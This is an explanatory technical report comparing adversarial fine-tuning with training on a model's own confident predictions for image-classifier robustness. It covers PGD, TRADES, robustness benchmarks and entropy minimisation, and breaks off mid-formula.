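# Confident Predictions versus Adversarial Examples for Robustness Fine-Tuning of Image Classifiers

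## Confidence, adversarial examples and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers show it many images that people have labelled, measure how wrong its answers are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers often fine-tune an already trained network, which means training it a little more, usually on fewer images.

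A classifier with high accuracy on its test images can still fail badly when the images change. The change can be accidental (fog, a cheap camera, a drawing in place of a photograph) or an attack, in which someone alters the pixels on purpose. Robustness means staying accurate despite such changes, and fine-tuning is one way to improve it.

Researchers can fine-tune a classifier on material it classifies confidently or on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, within a set bound, to raise the classifier's error. Researchers use "confident" to describe different things, including a label taken from the model's own output, a training objective that changes the weights to make the outputs more confident, and an image altered to make the output more confident and then used in training with its true label.

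### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

If a classifier gives three classes scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives softmax probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that softmax preserves the ranking of the scores, so the class with the highest score is also the most probable. Confidence is the probability of that top class, here 0.7.

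The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the usual definition, that a classifier is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Real networks are often not calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared LeNet, a small early network, with the larger and more accurate ResNet. LeNet's average confidence matched its accuracy, while ResNet's was well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error rose in every model tested when the images differed from the training images, even after a correction for general over- or underconfidence.

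Confidence looks only at the top class. Entropy takes in the whole spread of probabilities:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it is 0.11. The maximum for three classes is 1.10, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one class has all the probability. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.7, 0.3, 0) has the same confidence as the first example but an entropy of 0.61. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives softmax as the set of probabilities that maximises the expected score plus the entropy, so softmax favours high-scoring classes while keeping the probabilities as spread out as the scores allow.

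Unlike these two quantities, cross-entropy loss depends on the true class. For an image whose true class is y, the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to y. With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the loss is 0.36 if class 1 is true and 1.61 if class 2 is. If the prediction sharpens to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the loss falls to 0.02 in the first case and rises to 4.61 in the second. The extra confidence lowers the loss by about a third of a nat when the model is right and raises it by three nats when it is wrong.

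Entropy equals the average loss if labels were drawn at random from the model's own probabilities (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80), so it is the expected loss if those probabilities are correct. Computing it requires no label, which makes it appealing as a training signal, but it is only as reliable as the probabilities.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which determines how training adjusts them, is the vector of probabilities minus the label vector. If the label is class 1 and p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so training raises the first score and lowers the others. The gradient is the same whether a person or the model supplied the label. At p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it shrinks to (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), so training on an unaltered image with the model's own very confident prediction as the label changes the network very little.

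### Perturbation bounds and projected gradient descent

An adversarial attack can use gradients of the same loss as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. A digital image stores each colour value of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and a bound of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range. The set of images within this bound is called an ℓ∞ ball, because the rule limits the largest single change. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, say the allowed set should capture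 perceptual similarity, meaning that the altered image should look the same to a person and so keep its true label.

The simplest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every value by the full bound in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and checks again after each one:

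1. Start from a random image inside the bound around the original.
2. Run it through the classifier and compute the loss on the true label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value, and keep only the signs.
4. Move every value by a fixed step size α in the direction of its sign.
5. Pull any value that has left the bound back to the edge. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

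In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the weights and L for the loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For example, a pixel with an original value of 100, a bound of 8 and a step size of 2 might have a random start at 103. If the sign is positive at each step, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The value stays at 108 until the sign flips.

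PGD does not search every image in the ball, so it could miss one with a higher loss. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better.

In each round of adversarial training, the developer uses PGD to make new adversarial examples against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on those examples, using the true labels. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a bound of 8 and seven steps of size 2. Their network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Robust accuracy,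 the share classified correctly under attack, means little unless the attack and the bound are also reported. Their network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack and a common part of adversarial training. Researchers also use AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses it for its tests. Three of the attacks need full access to the model, but the fourth, the Square Attack, works without it, so it is useful against a defence that only obscures the gradients.

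### The same step with its sign reversed

Changing the plus sign in the PGD formula to a minus makes each step lower the loss on the true label instead of raising it. Li and colleagues call the resulting image a collaborative example. They ran 100 steps of size 1/255 under bounds from 4/255 to 32/255. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average loss was about 0.2 on unaltered test images and almost zero on the altered ones. Getting the loss to zero was harder on adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to a flatter loss around each image, which means that altering the image raises or lowers the loss less.

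Other researchers have created similar examples for other purposes. Li and colleagues mention "hypocritical" examples, which hide a model's mistakes by making it correctly classify images it would otherwise get wrong, and "unadversarial" examples, which are objects with textures designed to make them easy to recognise.

A further variant lowers the entropy of the output instead of the loss on the true label, so it needs no label. The resulting input resembles a collaborative example only if the model's original prediction was correct. Suppose the model outputs p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If class 1 is true, pushing the prediction to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) lowers the loss. If class 2 is true, the same push raises the loss from 1.61 to 4.61, and the image becomes an adversarial example in effect. On a training set where the model makes few mistakes, most low-entropy inputs made this way should be collaborative,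 while a harder set should produce more that are adversarial in effect.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) lowers entropy in a hidden layer instead of the final output. It applies softmax to the layer's activations, alters images to lower the entropy of the result, and trains on the altered images with their true labels. Low entropy in a hidden layer means that a few neurons dominate it, which does not by itself guarantee a confident final prediction.

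### Attacks, corruptions and natural shifts

PGD as described computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern that makes a classifier fail on most images when added to them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires the pattern v to stay within a bound and to change the predicted class of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. Its algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a prediction, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that would, adds it to the pattern, and projects the sum back into the bound.

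They tested it on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. With a bound of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a single pattern changed the predictions on between 78% and 94% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. None of those images had been used to make the pattern. The patterns also worked on other networks, and one computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the predictions of every other network tried.

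A universal perturbation takes little computation to use, since the attacker only has to add it to each image, but it is a weaker threat than a per-image attack with the same bound. A per-image attacker can also use any universal pattern within that bound. A classifier that withstood every per-image perturbation would therefore withstand every universal one, but hardening a classifier against universal patterns may still leave it misclassifying images perturbed with PGD.

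The papers also use different measures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not it was correct before. Sun and colleagues study targeted patterns, which are designed to make the model predict one class that the attacker chooses. They report the attack success rate (the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class) and adversarial accuracy (the share of perturbed images that the model still classifies correctly). These two need not add up to 100%, because the model can assign an image to a wrong class other than the target.

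*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, from noise and blur to snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark measures average performance on corruptions chosen without regard to the model, whereas PGD, an attack, searches for the worst case against a particular model. Its score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, a network's error rates are summed over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of these 15 ratios, as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%),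 so more of its improvement over AlexNet was on clean images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because the benchmark is meant to test models on kinds of damage that were not in their training data. Some models no longer meet that condition. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that huge collections of web images already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression, and that recent models have similar scores near the top of ImageNet-C. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately odd distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it up into bent vertical lines. ImageNet-C remains a fair test for classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

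*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) calls corruptions and adversarial examples synthetic shifts because they are made by modifying existing images. A natural shift uses unmodified images from a different source. Three ImageNet test sets of natural shifts appear often, and they measure different things.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models stay accurate on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original process as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, though the ranking of models barely changed. How much of that fall reflects the models is open to dispute, because a later analysis traced most of it to statistical bias in how the new set was built and put the remaining drop at 3.6 points.

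ImageNet-A measures performance on photographs chosen for their difficulty. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs from the web and removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets around 2%. Despite the paper's title, these are not adversarial examples in the sense above, since nobody altered a pixel. Because of the filtering, a ResNet-50 starts with near-zero accuracy, so almost any change to its weights can look like an improvement.

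ImageNet-R tests whether a classifier recognises an object without its usual texture. It contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected them mostly from Flickr for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

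Accuracy on a shifted test set can be a misleading measure of robustness, because a classifier with higher standard accuracy tends to score higher on shifted images too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% after the shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. For example, Recht and colleagues' linear fit for ImageNet-V2 predicts a score of about 64% for a model that scores 76% on the original test, so that model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual ImageNet-V2 score and 64%. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change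 in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should improve both, because one that sharply lowered standard accuracy could show high effective robustness while making the classifier worse on every image set. Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

### Which inputs, and whose labels

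Two questions sort the candidate training signals: where the input comes from, and where the label comes from.

| Input | Label from a person | Label from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural image | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-training on pseudo-labels; entropy minimisation |
| Altered to raise the loss | Adversarial fine-tuning | Robust self-training |
| Altered to lower the loss | Training with collaborative examples | – |
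| Altered to lower entropy | Democratic Training | – |

A pseudo-label is a label taken from a model's own prediction. Self-training means training on these labels, often only the confident ones. Entropy minimisation belongs to the same category but uses no explicit labels, and instead changes the weights so that predictions on unlabelled images become more confident, whether or not they are correct. When a deployed model minimises entropy on the images it receives, researchers call it test-time adaptation. Robust self-training makes adversarial examples from unlabelled images and trains on them with pseudo-labels.

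The two blank cells follow from the size of the gradient. If we alter an image to make the model more confident in its own answer, then train on that image with the same answer as the label, the prediction already matches the label almost perfectly, so the gradient is close to zero. Such images are likely to help only if the label adds information from another source, or if the training compares the altered image with something else.

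"Confident predictions versus adversarial examples" could refer to several pairs of cells in this table. Comparing self-training with adversarial fine-tuning changes both the input and the label, and usually the amount of data. Noisy Student, a well-known self-trained network in Taori and colleagues' collection, used 300 million extra images, which could account for part of any advantage. Comparing collaborative examples with adversarial ones is much better controlled, because the bound, the label and the procedure can all stay the same and only a sign differs. Comparing low-entropy inputs with adversarial inputs, both with true labels, is nearly as well controlled, since it changes the objective inside the same loop.

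The choice of test matters as much as the choice of pair. Self-training on foggy photographs could plausibly improve accuracy in fog without improving robustness to PGD, and a defence that removes one universal pattern may leave per-image attacks as effective as before. Some methods also combine both approaches. Robust self-training uses adversarial inputs labelled with the model's own predictions, so a good result for it does not show which of the two signals is better.

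## The case for adversarial examples

Researchers who favour adversarial examples argue that an attacker will use whichever image inside the bound gives the classifier its highest loss. Limiting the loss on that image therefore limits it on every image inside the bound. A low loss on the original photograph, or on a version altered to be easier to classify, does not guarantee a low loss on the others.

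### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put this into one formula:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the set of allowed perturbations S for the δ that most increases the loss L on an image x with true label y. E averages these worst-case losses over the images the classifier might receive. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimise that average.

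With cross-entropy loss, ρ bounds the error. A classifier that gets an image wrong assigns the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Allowed perturbations can therefore cause errors on at most a fraction ρ/0.69 of images, or about 10% if ρ were 0.07. Training on collaborative examples gives no comparable bound, because it controls the lowest loss near each image but not the highest.

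Adversarial examples also produce larger updates. If a perturbation cuts the probability of the true class from 0.98 to 0.2, the gradient on that class's score changes from −0.02 to −0.8.

It is less obvious that following this gradient lowers ρ, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst point gives a direction that reduces the maximum. The theorem's assumptions do not hold here, because neural networks' functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

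The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, partly because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. The formula also averages over all possible images, while training uses a finite set, and this difference weakens the guarantee considerably.

The method also needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM under large bounds, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every image the same class, even though they could learn the task from unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues attribute this failure to the more complicated boundary needed to keep each image's whole neighbourhood, rather than just the image itself, on the correct side.

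### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

The Mądry objective contains no separate term for unaltered images, so a developer cannot say how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, addressed this by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across a decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under twenty-step PGD, so boundary error made up about 41.5 points, most of the robust error.

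Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the two parts conflict. Two classes alternate along a line in strips as wide as the attacker's bound. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a boundary within the attacker's reach of every point, so its natural error is 0% and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures, so no classifier is best on both. The example proves that a trade-off can exist. Photographs are different because a change of 8/255 rarely alters what they show, so the example doesn't establish how much of the trade-off observed on them is avoidable.

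Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

Here f(x) is the vector of probabilities for the unaltered image, and x′ is any image within the bound. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight β. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image with its true label, and it improves accuracy on unaltered images. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the original image and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the altered one, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Lowering this term makes the output change less within the bound, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

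The attack in TRADES searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original, regardless of the true label. It has to start with a little random noise because the divergence between the two predictions and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

Researchers can also compute this second term on unlabelled images because it needs no label. Its target is the model's own prediction, so TRADES already partly combines the two training signals this report compares. The input is adversarial, but half of the supervision comes from the model. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would minimize the second term, but the labelled first term rules out that solution.

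Turning up β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a bound of 0.031 (about 8/255) and twenty-step PGD:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, the same increase in β raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The loss of clean accuracy depends on both the task and the method. With a larger network and β = 1, TRADES scored 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the 87.3% and 47.0% that Zhang and colleagues list for the Mądry network under the same attack. With β = 6, TRADES scored 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust.

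For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective bounds the robust error, and that the bound is tight in the worst case. They call the extension to many classes a heuristic. *THAT (2021)* argues that, with many classes, those with near-zero probability can account for most of the KL term, so training mainly reduces differences that don't matter. *THAT* replaces the KL term with a comparison of the network's internal features, in which large values dominate.

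### Early fine-tuning experiments

Adversarial training is slow. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so seven steps followed by a weight update take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than ten times. Starting from a pretrained network is the obvious way to save some of this computation.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which predates the Mądry objective, introduced an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. The attack treats the classifier as linear around the current image, finds the nearest decision boundary under that approximation, moves the image there, and repeats until the prediction changes, usually within three rounds.

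They then fine-tuned small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on DeepFool images alone for five epochs (passes over the training set), at half the original learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update). Robustness, measured as the average size of the smallest successful perturbation relative to the image, rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Test error on unaltered images also fell slightly, for example from 22.6% to 20.0% for the other CIFAR-10 network.

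Fine-tuning on FGSM images raised test error in all four networks, in one case from 11.5% to 21.2%, and sometimes lowered robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had made the FGSM perturbations large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, which made them several times larger than DeepFool's. To check whether size was the cause, they kept the DeepFool method but doubled and tripled its perturbations, and robustness fell again. Some of the enlarged perturbations actually turned a handwritten 1 into a 7, so the network was learning from wrong labels.

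This is weak evidence for the gains by current standards, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated the training images once instead of regenerating them as the network changed, and they measured robustness with the same attack they had trained on. The result about size is better supported, because it follows from the requirement that the altered image keep its true label.

### Robust overfitting and a shorter schedule

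In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) wanted to make adversarial training require less computation and overfit less. On CIFAR-10, they found that robust accuracy on the training images kept rising to the end of training, while robust accuracy on test images peaked early and then declined. Clean test accuracy also declined. This robust overfitting is a consequence of estimating ρ from a finite set of images. Jeddi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images exceeded 50 points.

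One explanation for why adversarial training needs many images is geometric. Ordinary training has to place one point per image on the correct side of the decision boundary, while adversarial training has to place the whole ball around that point on the correct side. With too few images, the network bends its boundary around the particular balls it has seen and misclassifies new images that fall nearby.

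The decline began when the schedule lowered the learning rate, so they tested the schedule. Starting from the same pre-trained ResNet-18, they halved the learning rate at different intervals. Longer intervals produced higher robust accuracy on training images but lower robust accuracy on test images.

Their method, which they call "slow start, fast decay", takes a network trained on unaltered images and fine-tunes it on PGD examples for only ten epochs. The learning rate begins low, so that the network does not forget what it knows about ordinary images. It rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly, before the network has time to overfit. Jeddi and colleagues compared it with adversarial training from scratch, testing both with PGD:

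| Dataset and bound | From scratch: clean / robust | Time | Fine-tuned: clean / robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% / 45.8% | 5,418 min | 88.2% / 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 62% / 20.5% | about 5,000 min | 68.2% / 23.3% | 486 min |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 68.0% / 45.0% | about 280 h | 69.5% / 43.0% | 32 h |

Fine-tuning does save time, but less than the table suggests. The 486 minutes appear to cover only the fine-tuning, and ordinary training of a similar network took 780 minutes. Anyone without a pre-trained network would therefore need about 1,270 minutes for CIFAR-10, a little under a quarter of the time for adversarial training from scratch. The two CIFAR-10 networks also differ slightly in depth, and ATTA, a competing shortcut, reached 51.0% robust accuracy in 134 minutes, though with lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, fine-tuning lost two points of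 robust accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues used only the PGD attack, so a stronger one might lower all these robust accuracy figures.

Starting from a better network helped. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 whose pre-training included a very large set of extra images reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy after the same ten epochs.

### Why the full perturbation can block learning

In 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a network for the task it was already trained on. Most now take a general-purpose network, often called a backbone, and fine-tune it for a new task with much less data. The network must then learn new classes and become robust to attacks on them.

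Ordinary fine-tuning does not make a classifier robust. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 models through fine-tuning on unaltered images, using seven methods that update different parts of the network. They repeatedly attacked the models during fine-tuning with PGD at a bound of only 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects in about 250 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 weight updates for most of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 updates, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the network first adapts general features and later picks up patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Robust accuracy declined more steeply on fine-grained tasks such as telling 200 species of bird apart.

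The curve resembles robust overfitting, but the cause is different, since nothing in this training rewarded robustness. Supporters of adversarial examples can cite it as evidence that robustness can decline while accuracy is still improving if the objective leaves out the worst case.

Adding adversarial examples from the first epoch can also fail because the network barely learns the task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) applied the Mądry objective to six backbones pretrained without adversarial training, on five small datasets. At a bound of 4/255, this happened to some of the networks, including a Swin transformer fine-tuned to recognise aircraft variants, which scored 7.7% on unaltered images.

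Ngnawé and colleagues traced the failure to a delay before accuracy begins to improve. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In robust fine-tuning with perturbations of 4/255, it stayed near zero until around epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech256, until around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and until after epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. The longer the delay, the worse the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. They suggest that the robust objective distorts useful pre-trained features before the network has learned to use them. They also observe that early in training, steps that reduce the loss on unaltered images increase it on adversarial ones.

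Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, varies the bound ε during training:

- For the first 12 epochs ε is zero, which is ordinary fine-tuning.
- From epoch 12 to epoch 37 it rises in a straight line to the target.
- For the remaining epochs it stays at the target.

With a target of 4/255, for example, the bound at epoch 22 is 1.6/255. These are some of the results at that target, measured with ten steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size:

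| Network and task | Fixed bound: clean / robust | Scheduled: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt, dog breeds | 68.9% / 31.6% | 78.4% / 26.3% |
| Adversarially pre-trained Swin, aircraft | 74.0% / 56.5% | 77.2% / 49.9% |

The schedule worked in the cases where the fixed bound had failed, and it improved clean accuracy for every non-robust backbone on every dataset. Where the fixed bound worked, the schedule often shifted the balance from robust accuracy towards clean accuracy. The fixed bound gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9 of 30 combinations at 4/255, but in only a few at 8/255, where training with it mostly collapsed.

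Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a different score, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all bounds from zero to the target. The schedule scores higher on it in all 60 comparisons that use non-robust backbones. Expected robustness suits settings where attacks vary in strength, but because it includes accuracy at very small bounds, it can rise even when accuracy at the full bound falls. Accuracy at the full bound is still the relevant measure for defending against a determined attacker, and by that measure the adversarially pre-trained Swin, fine-tuned with a fixed bound, remains far ahead on aircraft.

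Raising the bound gradually matters more than delaying the rise. When Ngnawé and colleagues jumped straight from zero to the full bound, accuracy collapsed and did not recover unless the jump came very early. Raising the bound linearly across all 50 epochs worked nearly as well as the full schedule. Choosing a random bound each epoch often failed on the harder datasets, presumably because large perturbations still appeared early. They also report that robust overfitting was negligible in their runs, so it may be less of a problem in this kind of fine-tuning than in the long training runs Jeddi and colleagues studied.

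### Choosing a network and an objective

Developers also have to choose a backbone, a loss and how much of the network to update. *A Guide to Robust Generalization (2025)* covers these choices more broadly than earlier work. It compares 1,440 configurations, which combine 40 backbones of 5 to 90 million weights, two losses (the Mądry objective and TRADES), three fine-tuning procedures and six small datasets. All training used ten-step APGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. The tests covered unaltered images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack under three kinds of bound, two of which were not used in training.

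TRADES did better than the Mądry objective overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The best configuration was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pre-trained with ordinary labels on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracies across the 30 dataset-test pairs sum to 19.79, an average of 66%. None of the six datasets has more than 200 classes, so the result does not resolve *THAT*'s objection about tasks with far more classes.

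The best backbone depended on the fine-tuning budget. When every weight was updated for 50 epochs, the best adversarially pre-trained backbone ranked ninth. With five epochs, or with only the final layer updated, adversarially pre-trained backbones took the first three places. The best score after 50 full epochs was 61% higher than the best after five, and 53% higher than the best with only the final layer updated. According to the guide, training just the final layer ranks the configurations fairly reliably, especially with TRADES, so a developer can screen many with little computation and fully train only the promising ones.

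The guide also reports that adversarially pre-trained backbones tend to do best when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pre-training. All of those backbones were pre-trained with the Mądry objective, so the different loss was always TRADES, and the advantage may come from TRADES itself rather than from the change of loss.

These results seem to conflict with Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that a fixed bound can ruin fine-tuning from non-robust backbones, since the guide's best-performing backbone was non-robust and trained at a fixed 4/255. TRADES may explain the difference. Its first term trains on unaltered images from the start, so the network can learn the task while the second term trains it for robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues' main experiments used the Mądry objective, which lacks that first term. Running TRADES with and without Epsilon-Scheduling on the same backbones would test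 this explanation.

### The current level of robust accuracy

Robustness is usually measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a test that the public leaderboard RobustBench applies to every entry in the same way. On RobustBench, a 2019 model that used extra unlabelled images has 59.5% robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a 2021 network by Gowal and colleagues at 66.1%, and two from 2023, by Wang and colleagues at 70.7% and by Peng and colleagues at 71.1%. All three are very large for CIFAR-10. CodeSOTA tracks only these three results, so the best score to date is at least 71.1% and may be higher.

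Accuracy under attack has therefore risen substantially since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, even though their figure was measured against a weaker attack. But a network at 71.1% still fails on almost three in ten small photographs in a ten-class task, under perturbations that barely change how the pictures look.

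## The case for the model's own confident predictions

Adversarial training needs a true label for every image, and its guarantee covers only changes within the chosen bound. Fog, a new camera or a switch from photographs to drawings can change an image by far more than 8/255. A developer can often collect thousands of images from the new setting but has nobody to label them. Researchers who favour confident predictions argue that the model can supply the labels, because its most confident predictions are usually right even after the images change.

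*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that confident, low-entropy predictions were wrong less often than high-entropy ones on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small, corrupted photographs in 100 classes. Heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss, so entropy gave a rough measure of the distribution shift without labels.

This doesn't yet show that training on confident predictions helps. The model is already right about most of the images it predicts confidently, so training on them helps only if it improves predictions on harder images. That depends on how the images are distributed.

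### The cluster assumption

Grandvalet and Bengio explained in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004) that unlabelled images are useless without some assumption that links them to labels. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. An unlabelled image could belong to any class, and the class probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the image doesn't help choose between sets of weights.

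The usual choice is the cluster assumption. It holds that images of one class form a dense group, with few images in the gaps between groups, so a good decision boundary runs through the gaps. A classifier is least certain near its boundary. High entropy on many unlabelled images therefore suggests that the boundary cuts through a crowded region, and lowering the entropy should move it into a gap. Grandvalet and Bengio add this to ordinary training by maximising

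Σ log p_y(x) − λ Σ H(p(x))

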